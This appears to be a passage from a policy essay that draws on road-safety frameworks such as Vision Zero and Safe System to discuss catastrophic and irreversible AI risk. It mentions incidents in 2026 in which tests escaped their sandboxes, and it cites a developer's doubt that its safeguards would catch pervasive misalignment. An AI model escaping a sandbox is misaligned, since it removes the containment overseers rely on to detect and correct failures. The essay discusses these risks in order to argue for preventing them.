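Elvik's objection to Vision Zero still applies at that point. If AI would speed up medical progress, delaying it would also lead to deaths. In an earlier paper, Jones found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. A zero goal that prevented any use of AI would be like reaching zero road deaths by banning cars, which Sweden never attempted.

### Irreversibility as an obstacle to forgiving design

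Limiting the consequences of a mistake works only if people can afterwards repair the cable barrier, treat the driver and improve the design. If the first serious failure of a safeguard causes an irreversible catastrophe, there is no later chance to repair the damage or improve the safeguard.

Car makers can crash real cars to see how well they protect a dummy, but nobody can safely stage a full-scale loss of control over AI. Developers can test smaller failures in sandboxes, though the incidents of 2026 show that even those tests sometimes escape the sandbox. In its risk report, Anthropic makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats, and calls it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment.

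Ann Williamson's criticism that the Safe System approach neglects error prevention was strongest where designers could do little to limit the harm from errors. That may usually be the case for irreversible AI risks, so developers would need to rely less on surviving misaligned behaviour and put more effort into preventing it.

The rule in road policy is to slow traffic where a crash would be fatal and no barrier exists yet. The AI equivalent would be to give a model less access, or postpone training a more capable one, until its developer can show that the safeguards work. Sweden applied the road rule unevenly, even with good injury data.
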